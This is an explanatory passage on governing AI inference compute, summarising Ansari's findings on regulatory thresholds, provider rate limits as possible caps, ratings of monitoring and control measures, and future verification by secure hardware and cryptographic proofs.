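Ansari finds that the training thresholds in the EU, the UK and the former US executive order put no obligation on inference. Ord observes that the EU's code of practice for general-purpose AI requires developers to account for inference compute. These findings are compatible because the code covers how developers of the most advanced models assess risk and does not limit how much compute a customer may use.

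The limits Ansari finds in force are commercial. Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and Amazon restrict how many requests or tokens a customer may use in a given time. They do this for billing, to prevent abuse and to share out their computing capacity. Ansari sees these rate limits as a possible regulatory tool because a provider can change a quota without building anything new.

Present rate limits are far too loose to act as inference caps. Ansari reports that Anthropic's lowest paid tier allows 30,000 input tokens a minute, or about 43 million a day. No model completed The Last Ones with fewer than 30 million tokens, although that figure includes output as well. The highest tier allows up to 10 million input tokens a minute for some models. Rate limits slow a customer down, so they would interfere most with work on a deadline and with large numbers of parallel attempts, but a patient user could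 still complete a long task.

Ansari's survey rates 20 ways of monitoring, verifying or controlling inference and finds that 15 already have technology in commercial use, though this does not mean they would withstand determined evasion. The survey rates rate limiting as adequate against only two of 12 kinds of adversary and partly adequate against four, and treats it as not applicable to the other six. No measure is adequate against a state with advanced capabilities that runs the model itself. The ratings are Ansari's own judgement, though a second rater checked seven of them and agreed exactly on five. Provider limits also cannot reach people who download open-weight models and run them on their own hardware.

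Under an international cap, each country would also want evidence that the others were obeying it. Providers can already count tokens, but outsiders have to trust the count. Ansari expects secure hardware that certifies how a model ran to be ready for this use in about two to three years. Cryptographic proofs that reveal neither the model nor the user's data are probably five to ten years away, because producing one for a leading model still takes far too much computation.
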